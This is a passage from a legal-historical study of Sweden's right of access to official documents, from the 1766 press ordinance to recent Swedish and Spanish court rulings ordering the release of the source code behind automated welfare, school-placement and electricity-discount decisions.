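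After 1772 the figure fell back to an average of 23 a year through 1799. If the right to court records had been the main cause of the earlier increase, more of the printing should have continued, because the king's ordinance of 1774 left that right largely in place. The average includes some much harsher years, which may hide a slower decline. But litigants seem to have printed their cases mainly because they lived in a country where people argued in public without much fear.

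Between 1767 and 1772 the Council met 78 requests wholly or partly, while printers issued nearly 600 political pamphlets. Even if every release had led to a pamphlet, releases would account for about one in eight. Including requests to courts and agencies would raise the share, and a single set of minutes could provoke a dozen replies. But access to records probably explains only a small part of the number of pamphlets, and it had more influence on the material writers could use in their arguments.

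### Official papers in the quarrel over noble privilege

It had been unclear whether the Council's minutes were open as well as its members' votes, but in practice readers had access to both. According to Nordin, minutes of the Council and of the supreme court, which was a division of it, appeared in print quite regularly. In 1768 Johan Georg Lange, one of the printers who had expanded before the ordinance, published *Herrar riksens råds utlåtande, uppå justitiæ cancellerens underdåniga hemställande*, the councillors' opinion on a submission from the Chancellor of Justice about the freedom of writing and printing.

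Both the Hats and the Caps used the new freedom. Lydia Wahlström, an early twentieth-century historian with some sympathy for Gustav III, thought that the Caps had introduced it mainly to abuse the Hats in print, and began to regret it once the Hats hit back. Her contemporary Fredrik Lagerroth admired the ordinance as a constitutional record, the first of its kind in the world. Hirschfeldt quotes both without choosing between them. Wahlström's view has some support, since much of the debate was crude. One pamphlet was titled "Letter from thieves and rogues to their defenders". An anonymous writer complained in 1771 that after four years of press freedom Sweden's wretched authors mostly produced gossip, political dreams and insults, but added that this was far better than limiting the freedom in the slightest.

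The conflict between Hats and Caps also increasingly became one between nobles and commoners, according to Nordin's 2023 commentary. It centred on public office. In November 1766 the Diet abolished the rule that kept the highest ranks for nobles, and Tilas's request three months later was about who had got which post. In 1770 an anonymous author posing as a nobleman published a pamphlet on promotions. He wrote that he was proud of the title his father had won in battle, but that it had not persuaded him he was "born a superhuman", and he argued for equal career opportunities.

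The best-known pamphlet of the period was *The Commoner Soldier* (1771), probably by a former naval officer, Lars Anders Chierlin. It described noble officers who beat and wronged soldiers of humble birth, then deserted them when danger came. It also claimed that the constitution's real purpose was to carry out the will of the people as expressed by the three commoner estates. Two editions totalled 3,000 copies, six times the print run of Forsskål's 1759 pamphlet. When the matter went to court, Chierlin supported his accusations by publishing authentic documents, and opponents and supporters responded with many more papers. The Svea Court of Appeal acquitted him.

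In this political dispute, Chierlin used papers that any reader could examine to defend accusations that a court could have treated as slander on a whole class of officers. Nordin does not trace how he obtained the papers, and a soldier's own papers might have served as well, so calling the case a victory for the right of access would go too far. The ordinance did protect the publication of Chierlin's papers, under §9.

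Commoners in the Diet meanwhile tried to deal with noble privilege by law. The privileges had the same standing as constitutional law, so the nobles could veto any attempt to abolish them. In 1770 Alexander Kepplerus, who represented the small Finnish town of Lovisa, proposed to get round the veto by giving everyone else the same rights, which in his words had "always belonged to Swedish men and inhabitants of the realm". Once everyone shared these rights, they would be ordinary law rather than privileges. His draft gave all non-nobles, whatever their status, age or sex, legal protection for their persons, business and property. The peasants took up and adapted the idea, and in 1771 the Diet had three extensive bills of this kind before it.

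The evidence does not show that open records brought the nobles down to this point. The Diet had opened the top ranks to commoners before anyone could use the ordinance, and the bills depended more on a free press than on archives. Nordin does show how much the tone and content of political argument changed in less than six years. Landgrén is more cautious, stressing that press freedom still had limits and that the views of the enlightened counted, rather than those of the general public. Nobody knows what most Swedes thought of it, and Nordin points out that historians tend to assume general joy without any real evidence.

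### The coup and the king's new ordinance

The nobles had been the monarchy's strongest opponents for half a century, but the attack on their privileges changed their minds. King Adolf Fredrik died in February 1771, and his son Gustav III was determined to win back the power the crown had lost. On 19 August 1772 he carried out a coup. Two days later he dictated a new constitution to the Diet, with armed soldiers outside the hall, and the estates accepted it by acclamation after hearing it read once. Gustav also restored the nobles' privileges.

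Nordin thinks that the coup would certainly have failed without the nobles' support. If so, the free press helped to destroy itself, since its pamphlets had done much to frighten the nobles. But Nordin may be too certain, because soldiers also backed the coup, the king was popular among the peasants, and many people were tired of party strife. A woodcut from the town of Nyköping praised the king for saving "Sweden's wretched land" and felling the spirit of party. Nordin thinks a local carver made it because he knew it would sell, and doubts that the court was involved.

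Within days of the coup, the king banned the old party names in speech and writing. The proclamation set no penalty, so writers had to guess what punishment they risked. They were cautious, and political pamphlets almost disappeared. In May 1773 the government confiscated *The Commoner Soldier*.

Nobody was sure whether the ordinance of 1766 had lapsed with the old constitutional laws. According to Hirschfeldt, the Chancellor of Justice asked the king and got no answer. The Svea Court of Appeal stopped applying the ordinance, though some of its judges disagreed. It reasoned that officials now answered to the king rather than the people, so free expression did not fit the new form of government. Höpken, who had praised press freedom in 1755 and questioned Forsskål about it in 1759, now called it the freedom of indecency and immorality.

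The court's opinion became public and started an argument in the newspapers. Per Johan Höppener, a quarrelsome court official, warned that letting officials control press freedom would give them powers that belonged to the king. On 21 April 1774 he tried to use the ordinance in its own defence by petitioning for the Court of Appeal's minutes on the question, so that he could print them. The registrar refused to accept the petition. Höppener left one copy on his desk and set off with another to see the king. A guard turned him away, but a second guard soon called him back to the registrar, who said he now had orders to take the petition. Höppener had the petition printed at once.

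Five days later Gustav III told the Council that the old ordinance was void but its substance was worth keeping. He said that people had abused press freedom under the former government but would have no cause to under the new one, and that a free press let a king learn the truth that others took care to hide from him. He allowed people to publish the record of how the appeal judges had voted, together with his own statement. He sent Höppener's petition to the Chancellor for prosecution because of its insolent wording, though the affair ended with a rather dubious royal pension. The burghers of Stockholm cheered, and many senior officials felt that they had lost.

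The king had written the new ordinance himself and issued it the same day under almost the same name. Most of the text was identical, and only a careful reader would have noticed the change. The 1766 ordinance let people print anything that the law did not expressly forbid, while the 1774 ordinance exposed them to prosecution for anything that it did not expressly allow. For example, a printer who published a pamphlet on the cost of the royal opera, a subject the law never mentioned, could not have been charged in 1770 but could have been in 1775. The king also brought back the death penalty for seditious writing, and in such cases the printer shared the author's guilt. He did not bring back the censor, but he had little need for one when printers risked such penalties.

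The right to documents survived in part. Hirschfeldt describes it as still standing, especially for court proceedings, with certain restrictions. Nordin says more specifically that Gustav III exempted all government records. The king nevertheless drafted a letter to Voltaire, apparently never sent, in which he boasted that the press was freer in Sweden than anywhere else, even England, because people could print the records of the council of state, "which we call the Justice Revision". The Justice Revision was the supreme court, so the boast may have been literally true of its judgments while hiding that the government's own papers were closed.

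In 1767 Reuterholm praised the ordinance because it let the inhabitants judge their officials. In 1776 a man asked for some of the king's letters to a provincial governor named von Segebaden so that he could publish them. The king and his Council refused, on the ground that the governor should not have to suffer the public's unfavourable opinions and that the public was no longer the judge of what officials did.

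## From paper to computer files, 1774–2024

Sweden introduced public access to official documents in 1766, but its legal protection was later interrupted. According to Hirschfeldt, the principle lost its constitutional protection in 1772, the press law of 1792 left it out, and it returned in 1809. The break lasted 37 years, and for the last 17 of them Swedish press law contained no access rule. Writers often state that Swedes have had access since 1766, a claim Hirschfeldt calls almost entirely true. Nordin wrote in his 2016 lecture that public access has been the norm ever since, although a few pages later he described how Gustav III closed the government's own files.

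The law of 1792 came soon after the assassination of Gustav III and was more a declaration of principles than a proper law. Press freedom then shrank further under his son, Gustav IV Adolf. In March 1798 the king ordered every periodical to tell the authorities in advance which subjects it would cover (Nordin 2022, *Tryckfrihet*). A printer who departed from the declared subjects risked heavy fines and losing his right to print. In 1802 the king put printers, bookshops, lending libraries and book auctions under the supervision of the Court Chancellor, whose instructions closely followed those of the censor of 1688. People had come to hate the word "censorship", so the government avoided it and kept the rules vague, which gave officials more discretion than the old censor had.

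Gustav IV Adolf lost his throne in 1809. The men who wrote the new constitution had lived under these controls, and they blamed the government's mistakes partly on the silencing of the public. §86 of their constitution let people print the documents and minutes of any case, except minutes on foreign affairs and military command and certain papers of the bank and the national debt office. The press act of 1810 set out the right in more detail, in words largely copied from the 1766 ordinance, and listed the exceptions in about ten passages.

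The estates revised the act in 1812, and that version, with amendments, stayed in force until 1949. It faced one serious attack, in the 1850s, when the government of Oscar I complained that the press was abusing its freedom more every year and proposed turning the act into an ordinary law. All four estates voted against the proposal, including the nobles, who had opposed the ordinance in 1766.

### Prosecuting officials who refused

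Until 1937, a requester who was refused access could not appeal. A court considered the refusal only if the Parliamentary Ombudsman or the Chancellor of Justice prosecuted the official for neglect of duty. Hirschfeldt has reviewed these prosecutions, which settled much of what the right of access meant in practice.

The most important case began in 1834, when a copyist named Dalman asked Statskontoret, a central government office, for an extract from its list of incoming royal letters for 1–22 April, and for all the letters themselves. The office told him to name the subject of each letter he wanted, and he refused. In 1840 the Ombudsman concluded that anyone entitled to one of the letters was entitled to all of them. He added that every authority had a duty to keep registers of its business, mainly so that others could check it. The Supreme Court fined the office's president and each of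 its members 33 riksdaler and 16 skilling.

Dalman was also the chief editor of *Dagligt Allehanda*, a daily paper dating from 1767. He needed a list because he had never seen the letters and so could not name their subjects.

Other refusals were pettier. A vicar in Varberg refused to give a reporter extracts from the parish registers because he considered the reporter's newspaper a scandal sheet. In 1902 a judge in Lycksele, in northern Sweden, faced a complaint that he should keep his archive open whenever there was full daylight. He replied that this was absurd in a place with daylight round the clock for a couple of months in summer. Each man paid a fine of 25 kronor.

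The Swedish parliament rebuilt the system in 1937 (Riksdagen 1937). Anyone who thought an authority had unlawfully refused him a document could challenge the refusal much as he would the authority's other decisions, and the country's highest administrative court had the last word. The reform also opened the documents of local government, which lawyers had argued about for more than fifty years. It moved the detailed secrecy rules from the constitution into an ordinary law, which Hirschfeldt thinks may have weakened the principle of public access.

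Lawmakers moved the rules because the list of exceptions had become long and disorderly. Ekman (2024), in *Offentlighetsprincipen och den nya sekretesspraxisen*, traces this to the growth of the state, which learned more about people as it took on more social tasks. At first, the only rule protecting individuals' private lives covered church records. Rules for criminal records, medical certificates and tax returns followed in the early twentieth century. In 1908 parliament made the individual responses collected for official statistics secret, reasoning that people would have no motive to lie once nobody else could read their answers.

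Since 1937 parliament has been able to add a secrecy rule by an ordinary vote, as long as the rule serves an interest named in the constitution. The Freedom of the Press Act of 1949 mostly tidied up the 1937 provisions. The substance of the present access rules therefore dates from 1937, though their statement of purpose goes back to the act of 1810.

### Computer recordings

Lawmakers had written all these rules for paper. When authorities began to move their registers to computers, public access to them depended on whether a magnetic tape was a document. If only writing and pictures counted, an agency could put a register beyond public reach by storing it on tape. Parliament amended the act in 1973 to deal with administrative data processing, which brought computer recordings under the principle of public access. The decade's other amendments, in 1976, strengthened the protection of people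 who give information to journalists.

Computers also created the opposite problem by making it easy to copy whole registers. Anyone could read a paper register, but copying all of it was slow. A requester with a copy of a tape had everything at once and could combine it with other data. As part of the 1973 reform that opened computer files, Parliament therefore introduced a new kind of secrecy rule, for personal data that the recipient seemed likely to misuse. According to the Swedish Supreme Court (2025), the government's bill, 1973:33, justified this partly by the need for some control over people who might build new registers from existing ones. That reason became important again when the Court had to decide a case about bulk release.

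### What counts as an official document

Chapter 2 of *The Freedom of the Press Act* sets several conditions that a record must meet before anyone considers whether it is secret. The invented housing agency from the opening section can show how they work.

The record must be a document. Article 3 covers writing and pictures, as well as recordings that people can read, hear or otherwise understand only with technical devices. Source code files and tables of scores qualify, as letters do.

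The agency must also hold the document. It holds a recording if it can make the recording readable with technical devices that it uses itself. Under this wording, it does not matter where the file is stored, so an agency that can open a file on its supplier's server whenever it likes probably holds that file.

The rule on compilations goes further. A compilation is a selection or combination of stored data, such as a table of how many applicants in each postal district the risk model sent to an investigator. Even if nobody has ever made such a table, the agency holds it in the legal sense if it can produce it by "routine means". This softens the general rule that the right covers only existing documents. The government proposed the wording in the bill *Offentlighetsprincipen och informationstekniken*, from the 2001/02 parliamentary session, together with an exception. An agency does not hold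 a compilation that contains personal data if a statute or ordinance denies the agency the power to make it. A reporter can therefore get the table of districts if the agency's ordinary software can produce it, but not a list of names that the agency has no right to extract.

Finally, the agency must have received the document or drawn it up. The moment at which this happens depends on the type of record.

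| Record at the housing agency | When it becomes an official document |
|---|---|
| A letter from an applicant | When it arrives |
| A software supplier's sealed bid | At the time set for opening the bids |
| A consultant's evaluation of the risk model | When it arrives |
| An evaluation by the agency's own staff, for a pending decision on whether to keep the model | When the agency settles the matter, or earlier if it sends the evaluation out |
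| A register that the agency keeps continuously, such as a log of scores | As soon as it is ready for the first entry |
| A draft decision | Only if the agency sends it out or files it |
| A backup copy | Never |

An agency can thus keep a finished evaluation out of reach for months by having its own staff write it instead of a consultant. The Council of Europe's *Baseline Evaluation Report* (2024), written by independent experts who monitor a convention on access to official documents, objects to this in a chapter updated in June 2026. It argues that a completed document should count as official even if the authority has not yet decided the matter. The experts also question the exclusion of unfiled internal memoranda. If such papers need protection, they would rather have the authority apply a secrecy rule, because it would then have to consider whether release does any harm. The Swedish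 government answered that unfiled papers are of limited interest and hard to find. That may be true of scribbled notes, but it does not justify delaying access to a finished evaluation.

There is also an exception for technical services. If the housing agency stores its files on another authority's computers, Article 13 prevents them from becoming official documents of the authority that only stores them. Under Article 9, an agency that sends out a paper for scanning does not "receive" it as a new document when it comes back. In 2024 the Supreme Administrative Court applied the exception to a document that staff at the National Audit Office were writing together in a cloud service, according to the government's instructions for a new inquiry, *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (Regeringen, 2026).

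### Secrecy and appeal

A document that meets all these conditions is official, but the agency may still have to withhold it. The seven interests in Article 2 only set the limits on secrecy, and the rules are in the Public Access to Information and Secrecy Act of 2009, which replaced a Secrecy Act of 1980. According to Council of Europe experts, the 2009 act has 28 chapters of secrecy rules with more than 450 sections, and a government ordinance adds 166 provisions in an appendix.

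Ekman explains that each rule has three elements: the information it protects, the activity in which it applies, and its strength. Under the usual test, information is open unless its release would cause harm. The reverse test makes it secret unless release is clearly harmless. A few rules are absolute, so the authority does not consider harm. These rules apply to information about individuals in tax assessment and in the production of statistics. Most rules expire, often after 20 years for economic matters and 50 or 70 years for personal ones.

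Officials can rarely release a document on the ground that the public interest outweighs the harm. In theory, parliament weighed the two when it wrote each rule. The Council of Europe experts asked how the wording of the rules reflects this, but did not get a detailed enough answer.

The harm tests also explain why an authority may sometimes ask who a requester is. The law presumes that releasing a patient's medical records would cause harm, so an anonymous request for them must fail. If the hospital asks and learns that the requester is a doctor at another clinic who is treating the patient, it may be able to release the records.

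A closed list of interests restrains officials only if courts interpret it strictly, and Ekman thinks they have begun to interpret it loosely. One of the seven interests is the protection of individuals' "personal or economic circumstances". An administrative court of appeal has held that all information about a company falls under economic circumstances, even if it has nothing to do with money. Ekman doubts that the constitution allows this. Her subject is official statistics, but if courts extended the same reading to public contracts, the companies that sell decision systems to the state would gain a good deal of protection.

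An authority that refuses a request must normally give its reasons, and in most cases the requester can appeal free of charge to one of four administrative courts of appeal. No court can review refusals by the government, its ministers or the Parliamentary Ombudsmen, whose office once prosecuted officials for withholding documents.

### Compiled programs on a screen

One of those four courts, in Sundsvall, received a request itself in 2024. A party to a case had filed two documents containing source code, which people can read but a computer cannot run until a program called a compiler translates it into machine code. A man whom the judgment calls A.E. asked the court to compile the programs and show him the result on a screen in its building. He did not want a copy or printout of the source code or the compiled version.

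The court in Sundsvall refused on 8 March. It had the programs only as readable source code, and a compiler was not among the technical devices it used, so no document it held contained the compiled programs. The judges said they could consider giving him printouts of the existing documents, but he had limited his request to the compiled versions.

A.E. appealed, arguing that the court could find a free compiler on the internet. The Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) rejected the appeal on 24 June in *HFD 2024 Not 35* (2024). The judges wrote only that the Freedom of the Press Act did not oblige the lower court to provide the contents in the way he had asked. They neither adopted nor rejected the reasoning about what the lower court held.

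The difference could matter to people who want to examine a decision system. Under the Sundsvall court's reasoning, the result depends on which tools an authority uses. The housing agency runs its compiled program every day, so it would hold what the court did not. The higher court's brief answer is less helpful to requesters because it can be read as limiting the services they may demand from any authority. Neither ruling decides whether an outsider could ask an agency to run its own program on a made-up applicant, though she would often learn more from that than from reading the code.

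A.E. could perhaps have obtained the source code and compiled it at home, with some trouble. Article 16 lets an authority release computer material as a printout unless a statute requires another form, though many authorities send electronic files as a service. An authority that provided only paper would charge 50 kronor for the first ten pages and 2 kronor for each further page. A 500-page program would cost him 1,030 kronor, and he would have to scan or retype it before he could run it.

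### Court records in bulk

The secrecy rule of 1973 survives in chapter 21, section 7 of the present secrecy act. It applies to personal data if an authority can assume that the recipient will process them in breach of the GDPR. Unlike most secrecy rules, which protect a type of information, it depends on what the recipient will do with the data. An authority has to consider the rule only if there are concrete signs of a breach, such as a request for a very large amount of data.

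The news agency Siren regularly asked the Court of Appeal for Upper Norrland for large numbers of judgments, indictments and other papers in criminal cases. It collected them in a database and supplied them to newspapers and broadcasters. Swedish courts had generally released criminal judgments to anyone who asked, even in large quantities. But this time the Court of Appeal released the papers on condition that Siren used the personal data only for journalism and did not pass on names, identity numbers or addresses through its database, and Siren appealed.

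Siren had a strong argument in Swedish law. Under the Data Protection Act, the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with the Freedom of the Press Act or the corresponding law for other media. Siren's database had constitutional protection. If the GDPR did not apply to the database, Siren could hardly breach it, and the secrecy rule would have no effect. The Swedish Supreme Court accepted that the legislature had probably intended this.

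It nevertheless ruled against Siren in February 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union had held in 2024, in a Finnish case, that a court may not disclose data on criminal convictions to people without a specific interest in having it. The Swedish majority concluded that EU law did not allow courts to release criminal judgments on a large scale into databases that are almost free of data protection rules. It therefore treated the GDPR as an independent standard. An authority must ask whether the planned processing would breach the regulation if it applied, but can leave open whether it does apply.

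The judges rewrote the condition in Siren's favour. The agency may search the documents itself and use names in its news texts, but it may not hand over the documents, or offer searches of them, in a way that reveals people's names, identity numbers or addresses to customers or the public.

Three of the seven judges dissented. Two of them, Henrik Jermsten and Thomas Bull, would have given Siren the documents without conditions. They stressed that the GDPR leaves each member state to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and that neither right ranks above the other in EU law. Several other countries, including Denmark and Finland, also make wide exceptions for journalism. The majority's worry about unregulated databases of convictions is understandable, but the Court has now imposed by interpretation a limit that parliament had not enacted. Two government bills on the problem,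 in 2017/18 and 2021/22, had failed to produce legislation.

A reporter who asks for a single judgment can still expect to get it, names included. The ruling affects people who want thousands of records, which usually includes anyone checking whether a decision system treats some groups worse than others. Convictions have special protection under the GDPR, so courts may be less strict with other data. A requester can also avoid the problem by asking for a compilation without personal data, if the authority can produce it by routine means.

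## Courts order the release of decision code, 2018–2026

In 2019 the Swedish town of Trelleborg told a journalist that the code of a program it used to decide welfare claims was not an official document. The town's position looked weak because, since the 1970s, the right of access has covered recordings readable only with technical devices. An administrative court of appeal rejected it within months. A similar request in Spain took almost seven years to succeed, and the government was then slow to release the files.

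### Trelleborg's monthly decisions

Trelleborg has about 40,000 inhabitants and lies in the far south of Sweden. In 2017 it became the first municipality in the country to let software make decisions in its social services without an official. AlgorithmWatch, in *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* (2020), described the routine. (The organisation investigates automated decisions across Europe.)

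A resident who needed social assistance met a caseworker when she first applied. After that she had to reapply every month, and if she did so online, software processed the application. It compared her income and expenses with the previous month's and fetched her tax data, income statements and student loan data from a database that draws on seven agencies. If little had changed, it granted or refused the money in under a minute, whereas a decision could previously take two days. If her situation had changed significantly, it passed the file to a caseworker. By 2020 the software handled about a third of the repeat applications.

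People had written all the rules in Trelleborg's software, so it was a rule-based system, like the part of the invented housing agency's software that calculates the 2,000 kronor. The housing act fixes the allowance with a formula, but under Swedish law on social assistance, social workers originally had a lot of discretion and were not supposed to generalise. Lupita Svensson, a researcher in social work at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that turning this law into code had changed the nature of the assistance. Municipalities had assured her that their programs followed the way social workers already worked, and she saw a risk that the programs had copied old norms and values along with the procedures. If she is right, parliament never voted on some of the rules that decided claims in Trelleborg, and a reader would have to look for them in the code.

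It was also doubtful whether a town could legally automate decisions. Since 2018 the Administrative Procedure Act has let state agencies do so. In a municipality, a committee makes decisions and may delegate them to an employee. Trelleborg and its lawyers thought that a program could take the employee's place, but the others who had assessed the question disagreed. When the town of Kungsbacka adopted the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. By early 2020 Kungsbacka had still not automated the decisions themselves.

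### An explanation or a file

Simon Vinge, who later contributed to *Algorithmic Rule*, was chief economist of Akademikerförbundet SSR, a union that represents social workers. In June 2018 he asked Trelleborg how the program made its decisions. More than a year later he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, and the town then sent him screenshots and a flow chart. He said he still did not know which facts led to a refusal. He and the union asked for "meaningful information" about the logic, a phrase from Article 15 of the GDPR. Trelleborg replied that it had supplied everything he had asked for.

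Vinge had a weak legal claim to what he wanted. The Swedish right of access does not cover explanations, and Article 15 gives a right only to the person whose data the system processes, whereas Vinge was asking on behalf of a union. Even an applicant could not have used Article 15 to get the source code, as the intellectual property firm Inventa points out in its account of the EU ruling on credit scores.

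In the autumn of 2019, the radio journalist Freddi Ramel asked the town of Trelleborg for the source code of its decision program. The town refused, and he appealed. Trelleborg argued in court that the code was a trade secret, but in February 2020 the judges ruled that it was an official document and that he should have it. A Danish company had written the program for the town's own needs, and the town now owned it. The judges noted that it was not a product the company still licensed to customers, and concluded that releasing the code would harm nobody.

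This reasoning is short because Swedish law requires little of the requester. Ramel did not have to show that the code mattered to the public or that he could understand it. The town held the file, and the court found no secrecy ground that covered it. The ruling came from one of four administrative courts of appeal, so it can guide other courts but does not bind them.

### 136,000 lines

The code consisted of 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, enough to fill 2,720 pages at 50 lines a page. The files were in XML, a text format that labels each item so that programs can process it. The data journalism firm J++, which lists the work in its *Algorithm investigations* (2020), went through the code for AlgorithmWatch and the Swedish weekly *Dagens Samhälle*.

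Some of the released files seemed to hold old sets of rules that the town no longer used. The rules referred to data that was not in the release, and they worked together with other software. With painstaking work, the journalists could begin to draw a decision tree, the chain of yes-or-no questions that leads from an application to an answer, but they could not be sure it was right.

They also found the names and identity numbers of about 250 people, apparently residents who had been in contact with the town's welfare services. The data seems to have been in the code, visible to the town's subcontractors, since 2017. Trelleborg had not checked the files before releasing them, so everyone who asked for the code also received the names. The town later reported the leak.

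Vinge said by email that having the code did not change anything. He was largely right about his own question. He wanted to know what makes the program refuse an application, in terms that people without programming knowledge could follow, and a tentative diagram does not tell them. A town that can answer such a question should do so instead of sending people 127 files.

Vinge's complaint goes too far as a general judgment. The code exposed a privacy breach that had lasted more than two years, and the screenshots and flow chart had given no hint of it. A flow chart records what the authority believes its program does, or wants others to believe. Readers could also learn something from the files about how carefully Trelleborg looked after a program that decided whether people could pay for food and rent. The obstacles came mostly from missing records: a list of the inputs, a technical specification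 and a note of which rule sets were in use. If those existed, the same right of access covered them, so Vinge's complaint is a good reason to request more documents along with the code.

He asked how anyone could hope to explain machine learning if a simple rule-based program was so difficult to explain. Trelleborg's rules were hard to read partly because the files were untidy, which an authority can fix. Tidying files does much less to explain a model whose behaviour nobody wrote down.

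### Gothenburg's straight lines

In the spring of 2020, shortly after the Trelleborg ruling, Gothenburg used an algorithm to assign children to its schools. Under Swedish law, the parents' choices and the child's walking distance must decide school placement. The city's program optimised for distance alone and measured it in a straight line. One of the parents, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg, described what followed in an article for the think tank FEPS (2025).

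A program can calculate a straight-line distance from two pairs of map coordinates:

$$d = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2}$$

A program needs a street map to find a route and calculate walking distance. In most places, straight-line and walking distances rank nearby schools in much the same order, but a wide river runs through Gothenburg. A child there might live 1.2 kilometres in a straight line from a school on the opposite bank and 2 kilometres from one on her own side. The walking distances might be 7 and 2.4 kilometres. The formula uses straight-line distance, so it would send her across the river even if her parents preferred the other school.

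Several hundred children ended up in schools on the wrong side of the river. Each took a place that would otherwise have gone to a child living near that school, who then had to go elsewhere and might push out another child. An ordinary appeal deals with one child's placement and does not change the program. Parents may also struggle to recognize a wrong decision when it depends on another child's wrong placement several steps earlier.

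The researcher, whose son was among the children, therefore asked the administrative court to review the legality of the code and the way the city had used it. She had requested the algorithm in about 20 emails but never received it, so she gave the court a list of the actual placements and an analysis that inferred the program's rule from them. The court ruled against her. It had put the burden of proof on her, which meant she had to show which parts of the code were unlawful and prove that the city had applied them.

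About a year later, media attention prompted the city's auditors to examine the system, and they confirmed her findings. By then it was too late for most of the children, and about 700 of them spent all of junior high school at the wrong school.

Her case is the best reply to Vinge because it shows that code can win a lawsuit even when it does little to help a reader understand. She had found the error from the results alone, but the court would not accept them as proof. The few lines of code that calculated the distance would have been proof, and any programmer could have explained them to the judges.

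She wants the burden of proof to fall on the party that has the code. That seems right, at least once an applicant has presented evidence as good as hers. The EU ruling on credit scores follows a similar idea, since it lets a judge see what a company wants to keep secret. If the Swedish court had ordered Gothenburg to hand over the program, a judge could have settled the question without anyone reconstructing the code.

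Ramel's route may also have been open to her, but her account mentions only unanswered or unsuccessful emails, and a requester can't appeal without a formal refusal. Vinge had the same problem in Trelleborg and had to turn to the Ombudsman. Spanish law handles silence better, because a requester may treat an unanswered request as a refusal and complain at once.

### BOSCO and the electricity discount

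The Spanish case began with such a silence. Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills, the *bono social*. Under the 2017 rules, "vulnerable" consumers pay 35 per cent less for energy on the regulated tariff, and "severely vulnerable" consumers pay 50 per cent less. Eligibility depends on income and household size, and six special circumstances, such as a disability or being a single parent, can raise the income limit. Some groups qualify whatever their income, including large families and people on the minimum state pension.

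The customer applies to an electricity company, which enters her details in BOSCO, a program run by the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO checks them against official databases and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. This sensibly keeps tax and health data from the companies, but a customer who gets a red flag normally receives no reason. She can complain to the consumer protection services.

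When the rules became stricter, everyone who already had the discount had to apply again by the end of 2018. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for software that anyone may read and change. Its paper *The social value of the freedom to study source code* reports that about 2.4 million households had received the discount under the old scheme, that an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria, and that BOSCO approved close to 1.5 million. The low number of approvals does not prove that the program was faulty, since many people who qualify for a benefit never apply. But rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public institutions. One was a retired widow whom BOSCO had turned down although, according to the FSFE, she was entitled to the discount regardless of her income.

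Such an error can be very small. If a program tests income first and stops when the figure is too high, it never reaches the line that exempts pensioners. Someone who reads the decree cannot see this, and neither can the electricity company. The program will repeat the mistake for every applicant in the same position.

### Four refusals

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, the source code then in use, and any other document that would help people understand how BOSCO worked.

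| Date | Who decided | Result for the source code | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2018 | The ministry | No answer, which counted as a refusal | None given |
| 18 February 2019 | The transparency council | Refused, but the ministry had to release the rest | Copyright |
| 30 December 2021 | A central administrative court | Refused | Copyright and security |
| 30 April 2024 | The National Court | Refused | Copyright and security |
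| 11 September 2025 | The Supreme Court | The ministry must release it | The public interest in access outweighed both |

The ministry argued before the transparency council, Spain's freedom of information authority, that source code was not public information because a program was neither "content" nor a "document". The argument failed, as Trelleborg's similar first argument had. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, nobody disputed that the transparency act of 2013 covers software. The council also rejected the ministry's national security argument because the ministry had hardly tried to explain it.

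The Council of Transparency and Good Governance agreed with the ministry that copyright protected the source code. It reasoned that source code is written text, which international treaties protect as they protect literary works. Its summary, *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*, gives the same reason. The specification and the tests had no such protection, so Civio received a functional analysis, which set out what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which listed typical applicant situations and how the algorithm would respond to each.

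In the same year, Civio revealed that BOSCO contained significant errors that kept eligible people from getting help, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. The program wrongly refused widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. The specification and the list of tests very probably helped Civio find these errors, although complaints from applicants came first. These two documents thus seem to have been more useful to outsiders in Spain than 136,000 lines of code were in Sweden.

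The judge in the first court, however, thought the two documents were enough to show how the system worked and whether it worked correctly. He added that an official body made the decision, using the program as a tool, and that a customer who was refused could always prove that she met the legal requirements. Both courts also accepted a report from the ministry's head of information technology. According to Civio's summary of the report in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), people who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and even get at the Tax Agency's data. The official's more serious concern was "zero-day" vulnerabilities, faults that nobody responsible for a system yet knows about. An attacker who finds one by studying the code can use it before anyone can repair it. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre agreed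 that disclosure makes the vulnerabilities of any program more severe.

### Judgment 1119/2025

The Supreme Court heard the case on 8 July 2025 and voted on 9 September. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), which five judges signed, annulled the earlier decisions and ordered the state to give Civio the code.

Article 105.b of the Spanish constitution requires the legislature to regulate citizens' access to administrative archives and records, except where it affects state security and defence, the investigation of crimes or people's privacy. The article is outside the chapter on fundamental rights, and the judges did not reclassify access as a fundamental right. They called it a constitutional right with its own content, which neither parliament nor officials may ignore, and linked it to the fundamental rights to information, political participation and a fair hearing. They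 also cited Article 42 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, although that article concerns the documents of the EU's own institutions.

In the BOSCO case, the judges read the exceptions in the transparency act narrowly and insisted that none applies automatically. Article 14 lists twelve interests that can limit access, but officials must apply them in proportion to the harm and consider whether a superior interest justifies release. The lower courts had skipped this assessment.

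The judges added a principle of "algorithmic transparency". Public authorities must let citizens learn the basic features of the algorithms that make decisions about them, which may require access to the source code. The judges required it here because BOSCO decides by itself, gives no reasons for a refusal, affects a social right of vulnerable people, and repeats any error it contains across its decisions. The Spanish data protection agency had already found in November 2024 that BOSCO's results were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which weakened the state's claim that it was merely a tool.

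The judges rejected Civio's argument that the code was an official text, like a statute or a decree, and therefore had no copyright. The argument had some appeal, since BOSCO turns a decree into instructions that settle each case, but the judges reasoned that the code was still a program, and Civio itself accepted at the hearing that copyright applied. However, the risk that someone might use the code without permission was not enough on its own to justify refusing to release it. Copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their costs, and these purposes matter much less when the state has written a program for its own public duties and does not compete in a market.

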